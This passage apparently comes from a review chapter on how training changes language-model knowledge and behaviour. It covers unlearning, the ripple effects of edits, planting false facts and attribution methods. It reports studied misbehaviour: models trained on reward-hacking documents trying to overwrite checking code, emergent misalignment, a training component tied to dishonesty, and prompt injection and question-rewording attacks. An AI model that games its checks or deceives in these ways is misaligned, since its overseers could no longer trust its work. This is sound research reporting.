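Some developers don't need to show that the knowledge is gone. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning as a step a company takes before offering a closed model to the public. Users of such a service can't retrain the model or alter its neurons, so they can't use most of the recovery methods described above. The company can also screen questions and answers, limit attempts, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to recover the knowledge.

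Limits on attempts can matter a great deal. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of drawing out a suppressed fact. Someone limited to three attempts has a 14% chance of getting it, while someone allowed 100 has a 99% chance. Goel and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of knowledge left in an unlearned model correlates with how easily known attacks can reconstruct it. As a further safeguard, they propose a risk score that a service could use to decide which inputs to decline.

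Gupta and colleagues recovered most answers just by altering the questions, which is why suppression needs these other safeguards. The defence is weaker still if the company lets customers finetune the model, and it fails if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. It also doesn't help a company that has promised to delete someone's data, since the shop couldn't truthfully tell former customers that a suppressed agent no longer holds their records.

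## How far do the effects of a change in knowledge spread?

Even a company content to suppress a piece of knowledge needs to know what else the change did. A model that loses its knowledge of anthrax may also get worse at questions about influenza, vaccines or basic immunology. Most tests of unlearning would miss this, because they combine questions about the target with a general exam and leave out the subjects in between. RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of an edited one, and it requires connections labelled by hand.

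### Measuring the loss at each distance

Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to measure the loss at many distances from the target. The ripple curve R averages the knowledge-delta Δ(c), the drop in a model's score on a concept c, at each distance x from the target:

R(x) = average of Δ(c) over all concepts c at distance x

For example, if accuracy on influenza questions falls from 75% to 60%, influenza contributes a loss of 15 percentage points at its distance from the target. Someone who wants to remove a whole dangerous subject would want the curve to start high and soon fall to zero.

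The questions come from an automatic procedure:

1. A language model names the topic of each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, which gives 584 topics.
2. For each topic, a search program finds the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and ranks them.
3. The language model extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The original and unlearned models answer all the questions, and the program averages the losses at each distance.

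This produced 352,961 different questions. Distance can be measured by an article's similarity score or by its place in the ranking. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the first article is about anthrax weaponisation and the seventh is about a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe. For Agent Orange, the list starts with an album of that name and soon reaches blood oranges. To check the ranking, online workers compared pairs of topics. They agreed with it 85–97% of the time when one topic was among the ten closest and the other was distant, but did no better than chance when both were distant. The curves are therefore more reliable for comparing broad ranges of distance than for comparing one step with the next.

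Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight caused the largest losses near the target, and for most of them performance recovered with distance from it, but the pattern differed for each method. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, performance recovered smoothly. TAR and GradDiff (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods on MMLU, a general exam, had reported only small losses.

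The pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM's curve was nearly the same on four models, and RMU's was nearly the same on the two where the researchers tried it. This evidence is slightly weaker than it appears, because one of the four models, Zephyr, is a finetuned version of another, Mistral. The pattern also depends on how long the unlearning runs. With RMU, accuracy kept falling as training went on, while with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

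Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the losses were far smaller on neighbouring questions than on WMDP's own because the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. This would fit with Gupta and colleagues' finding that they could easily recover answers by altering their questions. But RippleBench's questions test facts from encyclopedia articles, and WMDP's are more specialised, so the type of question may explain part of the gap. Rewording WMDP's own questions would test the explanation without this difference in question type.

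The curves probably make the effects at large distances look worse than they are. The methods targeted dangerous biology as a whole, but RippleBench measures distance from one topic at a time, so a question counted as distant from anthrax may be close to smallpox. Each question appears at nearly eight distances on average.

The right answer is also B or C for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the losses, because both versions answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference for particular letters. A model so damaged that it always picked C would score 44%, and one that always picked A would score 10%, even though neither would be using any knowledge.

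### What a false fact does to other beliefs

Adding a fact can disturb other knowledge too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an experiment on two small Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The researcher used SDF to add three false facts: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a dwarf planet in 2024, and a claim that calculations give different results in different places.

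A truth probe then rated statements from 0 to 1. For each false fact, the test included 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated statements. For instance, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The table shows how the average ratings changed.

| False fact and model | The fact itself | Statements it makes more likely | Their negations |
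|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes, 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Calculations, 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Calculations, 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, the probe's ratings of related statements rose for all three facts, but its ratings of unrelated statements changed as well. In the larger model, the unrelated ratings changed less, but the related ratings rose for only one of the three facts. The dwarf planet was a weak test because the probe's rating for its discovery was already 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one. Slocum and colleagues found clearer effects on related matters in a model with 70 billion weights, but they measured the model's answers rather than a probe's ratings of neighbouring statements.

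SDF also made true and false statements in general harder to tell apart. In the 8B model, the gap between their average ratings fell from 0.88 before training to between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. The false content may be the cause, since training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap almost unchanged. However, training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, a larger drop than the cake documents caused, so an unfamiliar kind of text can have a similar effect without teaching anything false.

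A related test asks whether a model can still distinguish real things from invented ones. For *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the researchers trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They then asked about 24 real things and 24 that they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite, and measured how strongly each copy favoured the word "real" over "fictional". These are the averages:

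| | Original model | After SDF on one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "real" for real things | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Probability of "real" for invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Separation between them | 0.938 | 0.620 |

The copies had become more likely to accept invented things as real, though they still recognised real ones. They did much better on famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where the separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the damage.

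One likely reason is that the training documents confidently describe something that doesn't exist, which could teach a model that unfamiliar names usually refer to real things. Training copies on documents about real but obscure things would show whether the false content causes the damage. The damage also depends on the training method, because a model trained to adopt whatever fact appears in a tag in its prompt kept a separation of 0.842.

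### From descriptions to conduct

Knowledge can also change what a model does. Suppose the clothes shop trains its agent on a handbook that says "Our assistant ends every chat with a rhyme" but contains no example rhymes. If the agent then ends its chats with rhymes when the handbook isn't in its prompt, it is using *out-of-context reasoning*, or acting on information it saw only in training.

In *Taken out of Context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 and early Llama models on descriptions of fictitious assistants, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, yet a model could respond in German when the prompt presented it as Pangolin. This worked only when the training data included varied rewordings of the descriptions, and larger models did it better.

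Anthropic researchers tested a more worrying case in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They wrote one set of documents saying that Claude often games its tests and another saying that it never does, with no demonstrations in either. Models trained on the first set became more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, and occasionally tried to overwrite the code that checked their work. Further training of the kind used for commercial models removed the most serious behaviour, though some subtler effects seemed to remain.

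These experiments stated the behaviour in words, but in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the finetuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the requests said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security. Similarly, after training on harmful medical answers, Kaplan's copy of Qwen gave bad advice and also became more willing to accept powers it didn't need. Other researchers have since reproduced emergent misalignment in several families of models, including reasoning models, and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

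Harmless training data can also have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and others finetuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century about 60% of the time. It might, for example, name the telegraph as an important recent invention.

### Economics answers that change other opinions

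A company might unintentionally cause a similar shift with ordinary training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 economics questions and had a language model answer each in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced way. The answers were dry and factually defensible, didn't mention parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of training data. The researchers finetuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and culture.

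A judge placed each answer on a political scale from 0 to 1. In the table, negative numbers mean a shift to the right and positive numbers mean a shift to the left. The business and workplace sets imitate material that a company might use.

| Training set | Number of questions | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
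| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | +0.152 |

Answers to harmless questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The balanced copy, which served as a control, also ended up to the right of the original model, so some of the rightward shift came from training on economics answers regardless of their slant. Comparing each copy only with the original therefore overstates the effect of the right-leaning slant and understates that of the left-leaning one.

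Three other judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gave almost the same pattern of scores, and a fixed-choice test without a judge gave consistent results. But the effect is much smaller on some measures. On a set of public opinion questions, a party-leaning score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. With Google's smaller Gemma 3, the average shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09.

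Some answers were extreme. One copy trained on right-leaning economics attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes. Another, trained on left-leaning answers, argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it, although it had been asked for the best case for violent revolution.

The right-leaning copy scored higher for extremity than the original model on prompts designed to draw out far-right views (0.28 versus 0.09) and on prompts for far-left views (0.31 versus 0.11). A shift to the right alone shouldn't cause both increases, so the finetuning may also have weakened the model's general caution about leading questions.

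Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the shifts, but unevenly. The left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten categories, while the right-leaning copy did so in only two. Scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one point for every economics copy, so an ordinary test of abilities would not have detected the shifts.

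### A training component that Anthropic removed

A case from commercial development is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, the training of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, included a component on business skills and withstanding adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this component had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, and left it out of Opus 4.8's training.

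In Vending-Bench 2, the two models each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs, which made the test, found no clear cases in Opus 4.8's runs of the worrying behaviour that earlier models had shown. The new model also earned much less. The last two rows of the table concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

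| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Attacks that succeed at the first attempt, operating a computer | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Browser scenarios with at least one successful attack | 78.3% | 62.8% |

The attack figures are for the models with reasoning switched on and without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Opus 4.8 looks better in the browser, but the testers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which favours the newer model. The computer test used only 14 cases. Overall, Anthropic judges Opus 4.8 to be somewhat less robust in several settings where it acts as an agent.

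Anthropic attributes the lower balances to Opus 4.8 falling for scams more often and negotiating worse. Opus 4.8 may also have earned less because it no longer used some dishonest tactics. Either way, the component taught skills and habits as well as facts. Leaving it out therefore removed more than a single piece of knowledge, so the case can't show that a particular piece of knowledge made Opus 4.7 dishonest.

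The two models differed in many other ways. Opus 4.8 did better on nearly all tests of ability and refused fewer harmless requests, and its score on a measure of overconfidence fell tenfold. It also speculated more during training about how graders would score its work. The card's account of the discovery gives no scores for two models that differ only in the business component, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain in honesty came from removing it. Anthropic monitors the effects of individual training environments, which makes its conclusion more credible than if it had only compared the two finished models.

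### Why does narrow training spread?

One explanation is *persona selection*. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and a narrow set of answers may make it more likely to imitate one kind. Someone who defends free markets in every answer probably has recognisable views on crime as well, and someone who uses obsolete bird names probably lived long ago. Graham and colleagues cite studies that found patterns of internal activity that correspond to such personas and showed that these patterns help cause emergent misalignment.

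Experiments that keep the content and change what it implies about the writer support this account. Insecure code written for a security class doesn't suggest a malicious programmer. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their economics answers in the usual friendly tone of an assistant, the political shifts became weaker. They also trained a model on food safety advice rewritten in the style of a wellness magazine. Its resistance to dangerous delusions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.58 from the original model's 0.74, though its training data contained no false claims. Tone can't fully explain that model's other changes, however, because its scores also moved on questions meant as a neutral control.

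Another possibility is that the model uses the same internal features for different things, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other. Copies trained on right-leaning economics chose "starboard" over "port" 58–62% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model, and they also chose "clockwise" more often. Shared features could explain this, but a persona doesn't, since few readers would expect a conservative economist to prefer starboard. The choice between east and west didn't change, so the overlap seems to involve the idea of right and left rather than politics in general.

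Co-occurrence is a simpler explanation, in which training on one subject affects whatever often appears near it in text. It predicts large effects on closely related subjects and small effects on distant ones, which is mostly what RippleBench found. But RippleBench measures the similarity of articles, and similar articles probably share both vocabulary and internal features, so its results can't distinguish co-occurrence from shared features. The two may also be stages of one process, in which a model develops shared features because certain subjects or opinions often appear together. A persona could form the same way, as a set of traits that tend to occur in the same people's writing.

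Each of these accounts is incomplete if it considers only what the model already associates with the new material. Rinberg and colleagues applied eight methods to the same target in the same model, and the losses spread differently with each. A developer who changes the training method therefore needs to measure the spread again, even if the knowledge is the same.

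## Does a trial in the prompt predict the effect of training?

To measure how far a change spreads, the shop must first train the changed version. A trial in the prompt is much faster because it needs no training. The shop could paste a page of its handbook into the agent's prompt, ask its test questions and then delete the page. If the results matched those of training on the page, the shop could try dozens of pages in an afternoon and train only on the best.

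Let D_prompt(k) be the change in the model's behaviour when the candidate item k is added to the prompt, and D_train(k) the change when the model is trained on k. The prompt trial is useful if the two changes have the same sign and a similar size, or at least if items with a large effect in the prompt also tend to have a large effect in training.

### Documents marked as false

In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues described a case in which a trial in the prompt and training give very different results. They call it *Negation Neglect*. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on Python. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was false and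 that nobody should believe it. They finetuned a separate copy of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on each set of documents and asked 50 questions about each claim.

| What the model received | Average belief rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3 |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6 |
| The same documents without warnings, in training | 92.4 |

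D_prompt is therefore 12.8 points and D_train is 86.1. The warnings reduced the effect of training by less than 4 points. Repeating them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference.

Two other changes to the documents worked better. When the warnings also gave the true story, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, the belief rate after training fell to 39.9%. When new documents denied the claim within the sentence itself ("Ed Sheeran did not win"), the rate fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, which was that a made-up man was a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank, apparently because it had seen his name beside the word so often.

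The problem extends beyond denials. Mayne and colleagues labelled documents as fiction, or gave the claim a 3% chance of being true, and training on them still raised a smaller Qwen model's belief rate from 12% to above 97% in both cases. They also trained a model on chats in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning not to respond like this. The model picked up the bad behaviour about as often as one trained without the warnings, although some other models did not.

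In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found the same effect in a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, using the original documents about Sheeran and the dentist. After training with warnings, the model treated the story as false in 22% of its answers about Sheeran and 0% of its answers about the dentist. Without warnings, the figures were 22% and 30%, so the warnings did not help.

### Why training ignores the warning

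Mayne and colleagues' explanation is that finetuning favours solutions in which the claim is true. To test it, they trained a model on the documents with repeated warnings, together with 150 questions whose answers denied the claim. The model learned to predict the documents just as well as before while denying the claim in conversation, so a solution that respects the warnings exists. But when they removed the 150 questions and continued training on the documents, the belief rate rose quickly. This shows that the solution is unstable, but it doesn't explain why finetuning favours the other one.

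One objection from readers was that models identify Harry Potter as fiction, so pretraining can't work this way. The researchers replied that pretraining data includes many texts that discuss Harry Potter as fiction. They recalled a trial with equal numbers of documents that supported the claims and documents that denied them in the same sentence that stated them. After that training, belief in the least plausible claims was near zero. The effect may therefore be strongest when a model trains on a concentrated set of documents with nothing to contradict them.

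Another objection was that the experiments used only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Varying the number of added weights didn't change the result, but nobody had yet tried full finetuning. Some readers also thought the model's reaction might be reasonable, since people who keep denying something may be arguing against others who believe it. That doesn't explain why a model trained on "Sheeran did not win" learns the denial, while one trained on "the following is false: Sheeran won" learns the claim.

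Part of the answer may be that finetuning rewards the model for predicting each next token in a document. The push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives "Sheeran" a probability of 2% as the winner's name, the push is 0.98. If an earlier paragraph has already named Sheeran as the winner, p might be 95% and the push only 0.05. A general warning that the story is false doesn't help the model predict the name, so the push stays large.

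Three results fit this account. Slocum and colleagues found that labelling documents as false had little effect on most beliefs, but that describing the false facts first and telling the model to pretend they were true did prevent belief. In a short unpublished test, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, without training on that paragraph, and the model did not come to believe the claim. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found in *New News* that finetuning on questions and answers about a new fact taught the model almost nothing if the fact appeared earlier in the same conversation, an effect they call contextual shadowing.

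Training can preserve the effect of a prompt if the model also learns to imitate the answers that the prompt produces. Penman trained the model on the unmarked documents and, at the same time, on the answers that the original model gave when its prompt explained that the story was fictional. The resulting model treated the Sheeran story as false in 90–95% of its answers and the dentist story as false in all of them. However, this method needs new questions and answers for each subject. Penman's alternative, Goggles, is a set of small networks that adjust each training update. Once trained, Goggles works on new documents, with scores of 94% and 76% on the same two stories. But he has tested it on only one model, and it stops working if the updates are smaller than those it was trained with.

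### A prompt trial that predicts the opposite

Sometimes a trial in the prompt predicts the opposite of what training will do. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned models on examples that mixed a useful skill with a bad habit, such as programs written to pass one visible test and fail the others. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for the bad habit. After training, the models showed less of the habit when prompted without the instruction.

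To find out which instructions would work best, the researchers measured how strongly each one produced the habit in the untrained model and how well it prevented the habit in training. The correlations between the two were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four settings, so the trial in the prompt accounted for about a third to four fifths of the variation. Instructions that cause more bad behaviour in the prompt tend to leave less of it after training, as we would expect if they make the behaviour unsurprising to the model.

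The trial failed in a fifth setting, where the model had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the instructions produced the habit when placed in the prompt, so the trial could not rank them, even though they worked in training. Small changes of wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "respond" in place of "behave".

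### Working out the consequences

Training has a larger effect than the prompt trial suggests in the case of Negation Neglect, but usually a smaller effect than it suggests for the consequences of a new fact.

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that a model trained on sentences like "A is B" can't answer questions that go from B to A. A model that has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, for example, can't name the film's director. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, giving it the same facts either in the prompt or as finetuning data. With the facts in the prompt, the model nearly always chose the right name out of four. After finetuning, it almost never did, because it always preferred names that had followed a description in its training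 data. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The difference was smaller on other tests. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the important words with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew. The prompt did better than finetuning on reversed facts and on deductions, such as concluding that gruds are rony from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony". It hardly helped when the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to. Finetuning also produced some correct reversals here, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. With a smaller Gemini model, the prompt did worse than finetuning on the deductions.

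The researchers then had the model work out consequences with the articles in its prompt, and added these to the finetuning data. Finetuning on this data often worked as well as putting the articles in the prompt, or better. A successful trial in the prompt therefore shows what a model could learn from an item if the training data spelled out the consequences, which a few plain statements don't do. The result may also explain why SDF does well on such questions, since its thousands of varied documents cover many of the consequences.

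*New News* supports this with 75 invented news items and 375 questions about what follows from them. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, so the correct answer to a question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen models with 3 billion weights or more usually answered correctly with the news in the prompt, but did poorly after finetuning on the news alone. In mathematics and coding, finetuning on questions and answers the model had written itself brought the larger models close to the results they got with the news in the prompt. The two smallest models couldn't use the news even when it was in the prompt.

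Finetuning also sometimes made a model worse at using the same news when it was in the prompt. A trial on the baseline version may therefore not predict how the changed version will respond, even to the same prompt.

The effect of training also depends on the form of the training data and the kind of fact. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, found that Gemini 1.5 models generalised better from questions and answers than from articles, and that numbers could be harder to retain than categories. The models also did poorly at using finetuned facts in multi-step reasoning. The shop's refund rule depends on a number, and applying it to a coat takes a step of reasoning, so an agent that handles the rule well in the prompt might handle it badly after training.

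Training works better than prompting when a model has to learn a pattern from many examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings generated by an artificial grammar, then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Finetuning did better than prompting on strings from the language the examples came from, and the two did equally well on other languages. The finetuned and prompted models gave individual strings similar probabilities when both had only partly learned the grammar, but these probabilities diverged as the models learned more. Similar results after a few examples are therefore weak evidence that the two methods will still agree after many.

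### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

A trial in the prompt can also fail because the model doesn't fully accept the item. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but still use its knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

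They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, after telling them to assume that one event causes another.

| The assumption | Accuracy without finetuning |
|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Close to 50%, the same as guessing |

Some of these questions are debatable. In one, the model must assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand and then decide whether rain helps cacti grow. The intended answer is yes, but a careful reader might object that cacti don't need the desert to expand. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that a weak result from a trial in the prompt can reflect the model's resistance to the premise. Persuasive wording may overcome some of that resistance, as the prompts Slocum and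 colleagues selected did for most kinds of false fact.

Teaching a model to handle such premises is also difficult. Finetuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised accuracy to about 90% for new information, but helped only slightly with contradictions. When Yamin and colleagues finetuned small models they had trained from scratch, the models learned the shortcut of repeating whatever the premise mentioned, even when it was irrelevant to the question. Mixing examples with such premises into the original training worked much better, with accuracy approaching 100%.

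### A model trained to believe its prompt

Researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme tried to make putting a fact in the prompt work more like training on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* introduced their method, *prompt-conditioned SDF*. Each training example starts with a fact inside a special tag, followed by a generated document that assumes the fact is true. The model trains only on predicting the document. After thousands of such facts, it should treat any new fact in the tag as one it has already learned. The developer can then test many candidate facts by changing the prompt, without training again.

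On simple questions about facts that the model had not trained on, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts added about 0.1. This belief rate is stricter than the usual one, because an answer counts only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. In a separate test, the original model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without mentioning the source. Some of the rise may therefore come from the model no longer mentioning the prompt.

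The new method came close to ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and on numerical estimates, except for events after the model's training data ends. It did worse on practical tasks and when its answers were challenged. With a Qwen model of 27 billion weights, about 90% of answers were consistent with the fact, but at most 20% were consistent with it and didn't mention the prompt. A tag that works on a small model may therefore be a poor substitute for training a larger one.

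The researchers next used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose further and matched SDF on some tests. But this reward is almost the same as the measure of belief, so a high score is harder to interpret. Suppose that, before this training, a model that believes the fact leaves out the source in 80% of its answers, and a model that is only going along with it does so in 10%, making the omission eight times as likely under belief. If the reward teaches both kinds of model to leave out the source 95% of the time, the omission can no longer distinguish them.

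The researchers examined the model's middle layers for activity associated with words such as "false" and "wrong", a measure they had not trained against. The original model showed much more of this activity when answering from a false fact than when no fact was present. The trained models showed about as little for false facts as for true ones. This supports the claim that the trained models believed the false facts. However, training also reduced the signal for false statements outside the tag, so it may partly have made the model less likely to recognise falsehood in general.

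### Which way the errors run

The errors of a prompt trial depend on what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Effect in the prompt compared with training |
|---|---|
| Will the model believe a claim that carries a warning? | Much too small |
| Will it work out what follows from a new fact? | Usually too large, unless the training data spells out the consequences |
| Will it accept a fact that contradicts its knowledge? | Sometimes too small, depending on the wording |
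| Will the belief survive a challenge? | Too small, compared with SDF |
| Will it learn a pattern from many examples? | Often too small |
| Will unrelated knowledge suffer? | Unknown, because the weights haven't changed |

Most of the errors that matter for safety make a change look milder in the prompt than it will be after training. A harmless result in the prompt is therefore poor grounds for training on an item. But when the model reasons well about an item's consequences in the prompt, the result overstates how flexibly it will use the item after training. The trial is safest when used to find problems early and to see what the model can infer from an item, with a small training run before the developer commits the change.

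The wording of training data needs particular care, because people naturally write documents for readers who heed warnings. If the shop's old handbook lets the agent refund any amount, a heading that calls the page out of date may be enough when the page is in the prompt. Before training on the page, though, the staff should rewrite the refund rule itself to state that the agent may not refund more than $200 without a manager.

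## Can side effects be predicted from the data before training?

Testing a handbook page in the prompt can't show whether training on it would damage unrelated knowledge or change the agent's behaviour elsewhere. Researchers have tried to predict these side effects from the training data. Some calculate how each example would change the weights, some simulate the data's effect inside the existing model, and some have people or language models read the data and guess.

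### Estimating the effect of one example

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's behaviour would change if the developer retrained it without one training example. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied this statistical method to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes them as one of the most widely studied ways to trace behaviour to data.

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. At the minimum, the average gradient of the loss is zero. If one example z now counts for slightly more, by an amount ε, the minimum moves to where

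average of ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Changing the weights by a small amount Δθ changes the average gradient by H Δθ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how each entry of the average gradient changes with each weight. The two changes must cancel out, which gives

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the behaviour B gives the influence formula:

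B(without z) − B(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇B(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

With the sign reversed, this estimates the behavioural difference D(z), and also the effect of adding a similar new example.

Suppose the shop predicts the size of its next refund with a single number θ. It trains on 100 past refunds with the loss ½(x − θ)², so θ settles at their average, $50. One of the refunds was $110. The gradient of its loss is 50 − 110 = −60, the Hessian is 1, and the behaviour is the prediction itself, whose gradient is 1. The formula therefore predicts that leaving out this refund would lower θ by 60 cents, close to the true figure of 60.6 cents.

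*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) explains that the formula works this well when the loss has a single valley and training reaches the bottom. The loss of a large network has many valleys, and developers usually stop training before reaching the bottom of one, so the average gradient isn't zero and H may have no inverse. H is also enormous, with 4 billion billion entries for a model with 2 billion weights. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the usual workarounds, which include approximating H, compressing the gradients and following training step by step.

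### Checking the estimates against retraining

To score these methods, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and record its loss on a test item. They then predict each model's loss by adding up the estimated effects of the examples in its subset. The *linear datamodeling score* is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the predictions put the models in the right order, and about 0 if they are no better than chance. For GPT-2, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each trained on half of the data.

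*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that adding up the effects of individual training examples assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. This assumption can be badly wrong for near-copies, since removing one may change nothing while removing all of them has a large effect.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, greatly improved the scores by avoiding the approximations. It works backwards through every step of the actual training run to calculate how the final behaviour depends on each example. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 on Google's Gemma 2B, finetuned to follow instructions, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026)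 report 0.995 for the same calculation on a language model with 92 million weights, finetuned on short stories. On an image classifier, they got 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%.

One backward pass covers every training example but only one measure of behaviour, and it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation per test item by estimating the results for 500 test items from 50 passes, but the scores fell to 0.39 for the language model and 0.34 for the image classifier.

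The high scores also depend on holding all the randomness in training fixed, including the order of the examples. MAGIC predicts how one specific model would have turned out with different data. A developer who retrains with a new random seed will see further variation that no method can predict from the data. The evidence is weaker outside such controlled tests. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers filtered or reweighted the data. *Under the Influence* adds that evaluations on pretraining data haven't checked whether the examples with high influence scores have the properties that matter for the behaviour.

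Forecasting side effects raises two further problems. The developer has to choose beforehand which behaviour to measure, and *Concept Influence* (2026) points out that the measure must be differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly with the model's weights. The developer could therefore use the probability that the shop's agent writes "manager", but not the number of refunds it pays.

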